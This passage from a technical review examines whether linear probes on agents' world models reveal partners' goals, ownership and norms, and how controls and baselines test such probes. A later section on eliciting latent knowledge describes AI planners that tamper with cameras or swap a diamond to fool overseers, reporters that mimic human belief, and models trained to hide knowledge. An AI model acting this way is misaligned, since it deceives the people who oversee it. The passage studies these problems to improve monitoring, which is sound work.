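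Cao trained linear probes on agent A's memory to predict which corridor B would take. The macro F1 score, which averages F1 over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by step 5. A receives its own goal at the start, so A's goal alone probably can't explain the increase. B's position might explain it, because after five steps on a small grid B could already be close to its corridor. Cao reports no probe on the raw observation, which would have tested this.

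Cao then added the probe's weight vector for a chosen corridor to A's memory during an episode. A's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-run behaviour did not change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector (1.35 times as large). Cao suggests that the policy gets information about B's goal from directions other than the one the probe found. A might also have corrected the false information as it continued to watch B. Both agents also used the same network weights, and Cao acknowledges that the probe may have picked up a by-product of this sharing instead of an inference from B's movements.

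Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had more success with a similar intervention in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained linear probes on driving networks to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later, and a second set to predict the car's own future position. They then shifted the activations for one nearby vehicle towards a different future position. The car's decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for a policy that imitates human drivers, in 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and in 40 of 64 for a model that predicts traffic. These are changes in the second set of probes' predictions, not in how the car drove.

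In the driving probes, the signal for a nearby vehicle became strong only in the last second before a collision, too late to avoid it. This delay could go unnoticed if the average score was good, as with the rice that spilled from the bottle. A probe for B's aims should likewise be scored separately on the moments just before A and B reach for the same tree.

Agents seem to learn about their partners only when the information is useful. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studied recurrent agents in a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The agents developed structured representations of their partners' abilities, although nothing in their design or training objective required it. These representations were much weaker when the agents could not influence what their partners did. This fits the prediction from value equivalence that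 A's latent state may contain little information about a neighbour that has no effect on A's rewards.

Only one of these experiments, *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), probed a learned world model for another player's hidden situation. Haile trained two versions of MuZero on Skyjo, a card game in which players try to finish with a low total and many cards lie face down. One version was standard. The other had extra heads that predicted the winner and the final ranking, and it also adjusted the latent state to a particular player's perspective. Haile then trained linear probes on 44,179 latent states from 150 games.

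All the latent states encoded the number of face-down cards well, with $R^2$ between 0.75 and 0.85. The standard model's $R^2$ was below zero for the total value of the opponent's hidden cards. The version with extra heads reached 0.168, but only after the adjustment for perspective. Haile concludes that the extra heads helped the model retain traces of hidden information.

The scores are hard to interpret. A card in Skyjo is worth about five points on average, so the number of face-down cards should predict part of their total value, even for a player who knows nothing about the individual cards. The score of 0.168 may therefore reflect the number of cards more than their values, and the standard model's negative score suggests that its probe generalised badly to the test data. Hidden cards also help decide who wins, so they are a more favourable case than the basket of a neighbour who never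 affects A.

### Ownership that designers build in

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) gave a robot an explicit record of who owns what. For every object, the robot stores the probability that each person owns it. It also stores permissions for particular objects and general rules, such as one against throwing away anything that has an owner. If it assigns a 75% probability to a wallet having an owner, it assigns the same probability to throwing the wallet away being forbidden.

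The robot updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{A owns it} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{A owns it})\,P(\text{A owns it})}{P(\text{forbidden})}.$$

Suppose the only rule is the one against throwing away owned objects, and the robot thinks that a mug has a 30% chance of belonging to Casey and, independently, a 20% chance of belonging to Blake. The chance that the mug has an owner is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$. If someone then forbids the robot to throw the mug away, the probability that Casey owns it rises to $0.3/0.44$, or about 68%.

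When nobody has claimed an object, the robot guesses the owner from the object's position and colour and from how recently each person handled it. In a simulation with 20 blocks, Tan and colleagues told the system the owners of half the blocks, and it predicted the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy. But they had placed each owner's blocks close together, so position revealed much of the answer. A probe for ownership in the orchard could also succeed by relying on position if each agent's trees stood in a separate corner.

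In a demonstration, a user stops the robot from throwing away a red object by saying that it is theirs. The robot later refuses a second person's request to throw the object away, but complies once that person claims to be the only owner. The robot's designers had already given it a place to store owners and rules that refer to them, so it did not need to discover the concept of ownership.

### Learned norms in Melting Pot

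Agents can also learn rules from how others behave. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies groups of agents that can punish one another with a beam in Allelopathic Harvest and a version of Clean Up. Each agent trains a classifier on all the punishments in the group to predict whether the others would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agent gets a bonus for punishing in line with the classifier and a penalty for punishing against it.

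Groups with the classifier earned more, because they were better at agreeing on one colour of berry to plant or one type of pollution to clean. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred.

None of these norms involves ownership, since anyone may eat any berry. The classifier learns from explicit labels and shares no layers with the policy, which receives only the classifier's yes-or-no answer, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show what the policy's memory contains. The classifier also needs little history, because it is given a single frame in which each player's colour shows what that player last planted or cleaned. A probe trained on the same labels would learn to predict the group's disapproval, which is closer to a verdict than to a feature such as theft.

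*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) includes a property rule that forbids agents from moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. The territories in the orchard are visibly marked. A newcomer watches three experienced agents and updates the probability of each of 68 candidate rules, assuming that everyone follows the same ones.

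As an invented example, suppose an agent at a boundary picks its own apples 90% of the time if the rule exists and 60% of the time if it doesn't. Each time it picks its own apples, the odds of the rule are multiplied by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After ten of these choices in a row, a newcomer who began 5% sure of the rule would be about 75% sure.

When the experienced agents followed five norms, the newcomer had learned 83% of them after 300 steps, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were among the five. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones, and others described situations that never arose. For example, the newcomer learned that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. A probe could make a similar mistake about ownership if B's trees were so far away that nobody else picked from them.

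Oldenburg and Tan supplied the list of possible rules and marked the territories in the environment. The newcomer had to learn which rules were in force, but it did not have to form the idea of a territory or remember how anyone had acquired one. It also stores its beliefs as one probability per rule, so there is no learned latent state to probe.

No one seems to have published a probe for ownership in the latent state of a recurrent world model, probably because few people have looked. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field and list the latent states of world models among the things researchers could analyse.

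A convincing test would have to separate ownership from the physical facts that usually accompany it, and gifts would help. Suppose B planted a tree and later gives it to C, so that C now harvests it and the other agents leave it to C. The tree's appearance, location and planter are the same, but its owner has changed. A probe that had only learned to detect who planted each tree would still output B as the owner.

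## What does a linear probe's score show?

Suppose a researcher runs the test with gifts, and a linear probe identifies each tree's current owner with 97% accuracy. That score depends on the latent states, but also on how much the probe can memorise, how closely the test data resemble the training data, and what else changes along with ownership. A low score is ambiguous too, because the latent state may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Most methods for separating these explanations come from research on language models and physics simulations, and none of the experiments below tested a morally relevant feature.

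### Labels that only the probe could learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity, as in the Hex study, is the difference between the two accuracies:

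| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

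In the orchard, a control task could give each tree a random owner that stays the same in every episode. If the real owners also stay the same, a probe can memorise them as easily as the random ones, and its selectivity will be close to zero. A probe can therefore show something about ownership only if the real owners change between episodes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the control task's assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its method, which prompts the language model for the label, reached 74.5% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method learns little by itself. A trained network encodes which word it is reading, which makes the random tags easier to memorise, so some of the control score reflects the network.

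### How many bits the labels cost

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. In their setting, Alice has the latent states and the labels, Bob has only the latent states, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

In the online version of the method, Alice and Bob agree on a probe design and a training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on it. Alice then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total is

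$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{J}\ \sum_{i \in B_j} -\log_2 q_{j-1}(y_i \mid s_i),$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels, and $J$ is the number of blocks. $B_j$ is the set of examples in block $j$, and $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the true label $y_i$ when it reads the latent state $s_i$.

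Suppose Alice sends 800 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits. If the later blocks take 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 bits per label, the total is 260 bits. A probe that learns more slowly might need 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 410 bits, even though both probes end up predicting equally well.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with this measure. On ELMo's lowest layer, an MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The random tags still had a longer description length, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, but their description length was never shorter.

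Voita and Titov's description-length method needs a different baseline for rare events. It counts the bits needed to send the labels with the probe's help, and they compare that total with a code that treats all labels as equally likely. If 2% of 10,000 states are harmful, that code takes 10,000 bits, but a code based only on the 2% rate takes about 1,400. A probe for harm has extracted information from the latent states only if its total is below about 1,400 bits.

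### Untrained networks and raw inputs

An untrained network can make a feature readable by a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes on each layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. With random weights, the network's first layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained recurrent network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 97.2% on the trained one.

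In *RIGIDBENCH* (Jain and Wu, 2026), probes on a video generation model recovered the positions of simulated objects and whether they were touching. The probes also scored above chance on a copy of the model with random weights, because the model's input already has a spatial layout. The gap between the trained and untrained networks was smaller with an MLP probe, so the effect of training was clearest with a linear probe.

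The untrained copy is a particularly important comparison for ownership. An RSSM with random weights still mixes each observation into its memory, so its memory might hold a little information about who planted a tree, which the current frame does not contain. If a probe on the trained memory outperforms a probe on the raw frame, this shows only that the memory retains information from earlier frames, which may not require training.

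A raw-input baseline is more informative when the model could calculate the quantity from its current input. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) probed a transformer trained to predict the paths of orbiting bodies. A linear probe's estimates of the force on a body correlated with the true values at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input. The transformer had therefore done part of the calculation, or at least made it easier to finish.

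### Neighbouring frames and rare harms

If a random split puts 80% of frames into the training set, there is a 96% chance ($1 - 0.2^2$) that that set includes at least one of a test frame's two nearly identical neighbours. Jain and Wu avoid this leak by splitting their data by whole video. In an orchard, even splitting by episode is not enough if the same map appears in both the training and test sets, because the probe could memorise which trees agents usually rob. Each map should then go entirely into one set.

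Neighbouring frames also make a data set seem larger than it is. Twenty thefts that last ten frames each contain 200 positive examples, but only 20 independent events. If four of those thefts are in the test set, a probe that detects half of all thefts would detect all four about once in 16 tries.

Small data sets can also push scores *below* chance. Suppose a researcher has collected five thefts and five harmless visits at each tree. At one tree, a random split puts all five thefts and three harmless visits into the training set, so the two visits left for testing are both harmless. A probe that has learned only that visits to this tree are usually thefts gets both wrong. Commenters on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a similar explanation for probes that scored well under 50%.

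Rare labels can make the score misleading even when the split is sound. A probe that always answers "safe" scores poorly on balanced accuracy, but a probe that scores well can still raise many false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 states are harmful, a probe that correctly classifies 90% of harmful states and 90% of safe ones catches 180 harmful states and raises 980 false alarms. About five in six of its warnings are wrong, so it would be a poor basis for stopping an agent.

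### A depletion probe that reads the clock

Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps and begins with a full patch of apples, which the agents pick until it collapses at a random step between 400 and 600. A probe that used only the step count, and predicted "collapsed" after step 500, would be wrong for 50 steps per episode on average, so its accuracy would be 95%. Its balanced accuracy would also be 95%, because collapsed and healthy states are equally common. The latent state could easily encode the time, either because the memory tracks it or because the agents' baskets fill up as the episode goes on.

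Splitting the data by episode would not help, since every episode has the same clock. A control task with random labels for each patch would not help either, because it tests whether a probe can memorise, not whether it relies on something that merely accompanies the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property.

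A better control keeps the link between a state's position and its label but removes everything else a probe could learn. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another.

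In the orchard example, a researcher would shuffle the "collapsed" labels among states from the same time step in different episodes. The probe that reads the clock would score 95% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero. But even a perfect probe for the patch would have a selectivity of only five points, because the clock alone is enough to score 95% on the shuffled labels. Testing at a single time step separates the two probes much more clearly. At step 500, half the patches have collapsed, so the clock probe would score 50% and a perfect probe would score 100%.

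### A relation that a weighted sum can't capture

A low score can also be misleading. Suppose two agents, A and B, never give or sell each other apples, so an agent holding an apple from a tree the other planted has taken it. Let $h = 1$ if A holds the apple and $-1$ if B does. Let $p = 1$ if A planted the tree and $-1$ if B did.

| Holder $h$ | Planter $p$ | Product $hp$ | Taken from another? |
|---|---|---|---|
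| 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | No |

A linear probe computes the score $w_h h + w_p p + b$. The scores of the two "yes" cases add up to $2b$, and so do those of the two "no" cases. If both "yes" scores were above the threshold and both "no" scores below it, the "yes" total would be larger. The probe must therefore misclassify at least one of the four cases, so if the cases are equally likely, its accuracy can't exceed 75%. A probe can reach that limit by classifying every case as "yes" except the one where A holds an apple that A planted.

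A least-squares probe does even worse. If the label is coded as $y = -hp$, it has no correlation with $h$ or with $p$ across the four cases, so the best weights are zero, the probe always predicts the average, and $R^2$ is 0. This happens even though linear probes can read $h$ and $p$ separately without error. If the latent state also has a direction for the product $hp$, a linear probe is right every time. Disc colour in Othello is a product of the same kind, which is why new labels helped there.

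The 75% limit applies only when all four cases are equally common. If B never takes A's apples, a linear probe can be perfectly accurate by outputting "yes" when $h - p$ equals 2. That probe detects only A holding B's apples, not the general relation.

### Relations that become readable by accident

A network can contain a direction for "taken from another" without having learned anything about taking. Suppose one of its units happens to combine the two facts with weights of 1 and 0.5 and sets negative results to zero:

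$$r = \max(0,\ h + 0.5p).$$

Across the four cases in the table, $r$ equals 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the product follows exactly:

$$hp = 4r - 2h - p - 2.$$

This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe that can read $h$, $p$ and $r$ now scores 100%. The weights have nothing to do with theft, and any unit of this form would work as long as neither weight is zero. A layer of random units will therefore almost always make the relation readable, at least when there is little noise.

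Something similar may happen in language models. "Taken from another" is the exclusive or (XOR) of "A holds it" and "A planted it", meaning that exactly one of the two is true. In the LessWrong post, linear probes could read XORs of features in Llama 2, even though these XORs seemed useless to the model. Someone in the discussion suggested that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Another participant tried a different model and predicted each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which a probe could also reach by predicting a simple "or".

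*Compressed Computation* (2025) found an accidental XOR in a small network built to compute "and". A linear readout needed weights no larger than 4 for one of the original features but up to 13.3 for the XOR. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so a probe with a strong penalty may miss a relation that one with a weak penalty finds. Researchers should therefore report how the score changes with the penalty. They should also run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe scores equally well on the copy, the score is not evidence that the model learned about taking during training.

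### Directions, magnitudes and circles

The linear representation hypothesis states that networks store features as directions. In its simplest form, a latent state is a sum

$$s = \sum_i z_i a_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its direction. The weak version of the hypothesis is that networks store some features this way, and the strong version is that they store all of them this way. Many successful linear probes support the weak version. But a failed linear probe is good evidence that a feature is missing only if the strong version is true.

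Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a counterexample in gated recurrent units, the type of network that updates DreamerV3's memory. Their networks read up to nine random symbols and then had to repeat them. The team tested different theories of how the memory stores the symbols by editing it to replace some of them and checking whether the network then produced the edited sequence:

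| Numbers in memory | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | Same directions at different magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks used the same directions for a symbol wherever it appeared and recorded its position by magnitude. A linear probe can fail to read information stored this way. Suppose a memory stores who planted each of two trees in a single number, $m = x_1 + 0.1x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 for A and −1 for B. The possible values are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, so $m$ determines both planters. Yet a linear probe for the second tree has an $R^2$ of only 0.01 and can't be more than 75% accurate, because it can't first work out $x_1$ and subtract it.

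In the networks with 64 numbers, MLP probes that predicted all the symbols at once failed as well. A probe that decoded the symbols one at a time, removing each before reading the next, was almost perfect. So even when a nonlinear probe fails, the information may still be there.

This may not be a serious problem for DreamerV3. Its memory has up to 8,192 numbers, and the larger networks in the experiment did have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues also note that storage by magnitude suits recall in a fixed order. An agent that meets trees in any order would need a more flexible way to look up each owner. But DreamerV3 has far more to store than nine symbols, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that large models could face similar pressure to compress.

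Other features need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days. They still call these features linear in one sense, because the circle lies in a small flat part of the latent space.

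How well a linear probe recovers a circular feature depends on the label. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, two linear probes can recover the horizontal and vertical coordinates perfectly. A single linear probe for the day's number, from 0 to 6, reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.66, because day 6 is next to day 0 on the circle. The direction in which B is walking is also circular, so a researcher should probe for its sine and cosine instead of its angle.

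Latent states can form a circle without representing a continuous quantity. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the space between neighbouring days to encode the time of day. Clock times moved the latent state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. The days behaved like seven separate states, so a probe's intermediate scores between two labelled values may not correspond to anything the model represents.

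### Linear probes or stronger ones?

Alain and Bengio argue for linear probes because the usefulness of information depends on its form as well as its amount. A list of a picture's bytes can contain more information about a lion than a small photograph does, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time. Later layers of a network can't add information about the input, yet probes often do better on them. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% on the input to 31% on the last layer they tested. Linear probes are also practical to train, because the usual training problem has no local optimum worse than the best solution.

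This argument is weaker for a world model whose other parts can read nonlinear information. DreamerV3's actor and reward head have their own hidden layers, so they could use a feature that a linear probe misses. In DIAMOND, for example, an MLP read the ball's position from a layer where a linear probe failed.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the strongest probe available when the aim is to estimate the mutual information between a latent state and a label, because every probe gives a lower bound and a better probe gives a tighter one. They also reject the idea that a probe should be bad at memorising. They argue that the ideal probe for a control task with random tags is a look-up table, and that much of knowing a language is knowing individual words.

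Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their argument. A language model almost never gives two sentences exactly the same activations, so a perfect probe could work out the sentence from the activations and then the label from the sentence. The activations therefore contain as much information about the label as the sentence does, whether or not the network has learned anything useful, and a perfect probe would measure the language rather than the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, and description length is one way to measure that.

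The same applies to an RSSM's memory. Two different histories almost never produce identical vectors, even in an untrained copy, so a perfect probe might work out who planted every tree from tiny differences between the vectors, but that would not mean the agent could use the information.

Internò and colleagues make the opposite case, that powerful probes can corrupt what they measure. For the orbiting bodies, they compared several ways of reading the force, using test systems unlike those in the training data:

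| Method | Correlation | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| MLP probe on the frozen model | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Retraining the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The drop to 0.05 came from retraining the whole model, which changes the latent states. The retraining data always used the same star mass, and the model lost information about speed and distance. In a simulated supernova, retraining had the opposite effect. The best linear probe had a correlation of 0.21 with the internal energy, while the retrained model reached 0.71, apparently because it learned the task from the new labels. Retraining can therefore remove features from a model or add new ones.

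These results strongly support freezing the model but only weakly support avoiding MLP probes. An MLP probe can't corrupt a frozen model, and here its correlation was close to the linear probe's and its percentage error was slightly smaller. In the simulations of a turbulent gas layer and a red supergiant star, the MLP's correlations were 0.11 and 0.09 lower than the linear probe's, while its percentage errors were almost the same. For a feature such as "taken from another", which may depend on a product, it makes sense to train both kinds of probe on the frozen latent states and use the same untrained copy of the model as a baseline for both.

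## Will a probe still be right in cases nobody has labelled?

Controls and baselines can check a probe only on labelled cases. In a simulator this is a minor limitation, because the label function can use events that no camera shows. Outside a simulator, people have to supply the labels, and they can't label the cases they don't understand, which are the ones where a probe for harm would be most useful.

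Suppose people watch the orchard through a camera and label the visits in which they can tell whether B lost apples. Two different probes could fit these labels perfectly. One tracks whether B lost apples, and the other tracks whether someone watching the camera would believe that B did. They disagree only when appearances mislead:

| What A does | Did B lose apples? | Would an observer believe so? | Label |
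|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from B's tree in full view | Yes | Yes | Harm |
| Walks past B's tree | No | No | No harm |
| Takes B's apples and hangs up painted wooden ones | Yes | No | None |
| Removes rotten apples at B's request | No | Yes | None |

If people did label the visit with the wooden apples, they would probably label it "no harm". The probe that tracks the observer's belief would then fit the labels better than the one that tracks the loss.

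### Which fact does a linear probe pick up?

The way researchers fit a linear probe partly determines which fact it tracks. Let $t = 1$ if B lost apples and $-1$ if not, and let $o = 1$ if an observer would believe that B lost apples and $-1$ if not. Suppose one latent coordinate equals $t$ and another equals $k\,o$, where $k$ is large if the latent state records appearances more strongly than losses. In all the labelled cases, $t = o$. Ridge regression with a very small penalty picks the smallest weights that fit the labels, which gives the score

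$$\hat y = \frac{t + k^2 o}{1 + k^2}.$$

For the wooden apples, $t = 1$ and $o = -1$. With $k = 0.5$ the score is 0.6, so the probe correctly predicts "harm". With $k = 1$ the score is 0, which is on the threshold, and with $k = 2$ it is −0.6, so the probe predicts "no harm". For each value of $k$, the probe classifies every held-out labelled visit correctly, and more visits of the same kind would leave its weights unchanged.

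A world model that reconstructs images probably has a large $k$. Every image of the tree trains the model to record how the tree looks, but the swap affects training only if it changes some later image. If the researcher could add a few correctly labelled swaps, only a probe that relied on $t$ alone would fit all the labels.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem for a planning agent in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses the camera images and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show. The AI then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their predicted videos look perfect.

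The predictor must infer that the plan involves a trick in order to predict such a video accurately. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has inferred. A probe is a very small reporter. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter a direct translator if it reads the answer from the predictor's internal state, and a human simulator if it computes what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

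They look for a training method that would produce a direct translator in every conceivable case. One side proposes a method, and the other tries to describe a possible situation in which it fails. For these situations, they assume that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by arrows that show how each depends on others. The main rounds went as follows:

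| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A person plans the trick and supplies the label | The reporter simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick that people could think of |
| AI assistants teach people more about the world | Training a network may uncover facts more cheaply than people can learn them, even with help |
| People adopt the most predictive model that a search can find | That model may have no variable for "diamond" |
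| Penalise complex reporters | Translating from a huge predictor may be more complex than simulating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | Simulating a person may be quick in all the training cases |
| Penalise reporters that rely on late steps in the predictor's computation | The predictor may settle what a person will believe before it settles what happens |
| Penalise reporters that also work with other predictors | A human simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers for any other |
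| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across cases | A human simulator can learn to pass every check that people can apply |

The penalty on late steps fails, for example, if a robber first tampers with the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it has not yet computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible would report that the diamond is safe.

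A counterexample only has to be possible, so having one doesn't make any of these proposals useless in practice. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists for the worst case.

A linear probe is too simple to carry out a person's reasoning, so it can act as a human simulator only if the latent state already has a direction for what the person would conclude. This is likely for B's apples, since the predicted image shows whether the tree looks full. A linear probe could also fail as a direct translator if the latent state stores B's loss in a nonlinear form.

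ELK also assumes that the predictor has the relevant knowledge. In the clear cases that Christiano and colleagues consider, knowing the fact helps the predictor do its training task. If the wooden apples never looked or behaved differently from real ones, nothing would train the predictor to represent the swap, and there would be no latent knowledge to elicit.

### An experiment and a theorem

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether linear probes track the truth or the model's output when the two differ. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The team made 96 such models from eight language models and 12 sets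 of questions.

They trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. For Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the labels don't determine which of them a probe learns to predict. The score is the share of a gap that the probe recovers,

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}},$$

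where the floor comes from probes trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling from probes trained on the truth. These averaged 0.53 and 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. When the questions did not also become harder, it recovered 89%. Probes on middle layers transferred more reliably than probes on later ones.

This is good evidence that a linear probe can stay accurate where the model's output is wrong. But the test favoured the probe, because the team had trained every model to give the correct answers for Alice. By contrast, nobody ever trains agent A to report B's losses correctly.

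ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead looks for signs that a prediction has an unusual cause, such as a tampered camera. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version, a detector that learned what probe outputs usually look like on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. Some of this success may come from Bob's name, which never appeared in the detector's training data. In the orchard, such a detector might flag the wooden apples, but it might also flag an unusual visit that was harmless.

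*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about training an agent to answer questions honestly, meaning to give the answer it considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the mistakes. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may still produce an agent that reproduces the evaluator's judgements.

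The theorems concern agents, but the second has a close parallel for probes, since a probe's training also scores only its answers on labelled cases. Among probes that fit those cases equally well, ridge regression picks the one with the smallest weights, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. However, small weights favour whichever fact the latent state records more strongly.

Other work has tried to rely less on labels that people can check:

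- *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) tests methods that learn only from cases where the measurements are accurate, and then have to predict the real outcome where they are not.
- *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained language models without human labels and matched or exceeded human supervision on its tasks. The unsupervised probes in the experiment with Alice and Bob did less well, recovering 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions.
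- *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how good its evaluator is, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. A probe could similarly receive a number for how much the labeller could see, though the highest setting would be an extrapolation.

Some methods that work for language models have no equivalent for a game-playing agent. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use facts that they denied knowing. The most effective way to extract these facts was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue it. This method can't be used on an agent that only moves and picks apples, because it gives no replies.

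### Concepts that the agent's model may lack

A direct translator can only report a feature if the model's latent state contains something that corresponds to it. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that what people value depends on variables in their own model of the world. For example, we want other people, including those we will never meet, to be happy and not just to look happy. Suppose an AI asks us to rank possible worlds from pictures of them. If we give low ranks to worlds whose pictures show mass graves, the AI may conclude that we want genocides kept out of the news rather than prevented.

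This part of the problem resembles the human simulator, but Wentworth mainly asks what, if anything, our variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, but a model that predicts the world well will have no ghosts in it. Trees are an easier case because what we learn about one tree helps us predict others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to pick out the same pattern.

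By this reasoning, A's model should represent ownership when owners guard their property and other agents stay away from it, because a variable for "B's tree" then helps A predict what will happen. If nobody acts differently because of who owns what, ownership is probably just the researcher's convention and not part of A's model.

A probe for ownership could score well even if A's model has no variable for ownership. It could combine variables that the model does have, such as who planted the tree and who usually stands near it, and be right until someone gives the tree away. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the developers and the agent use the same variables.

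### Probes trained on moral labels

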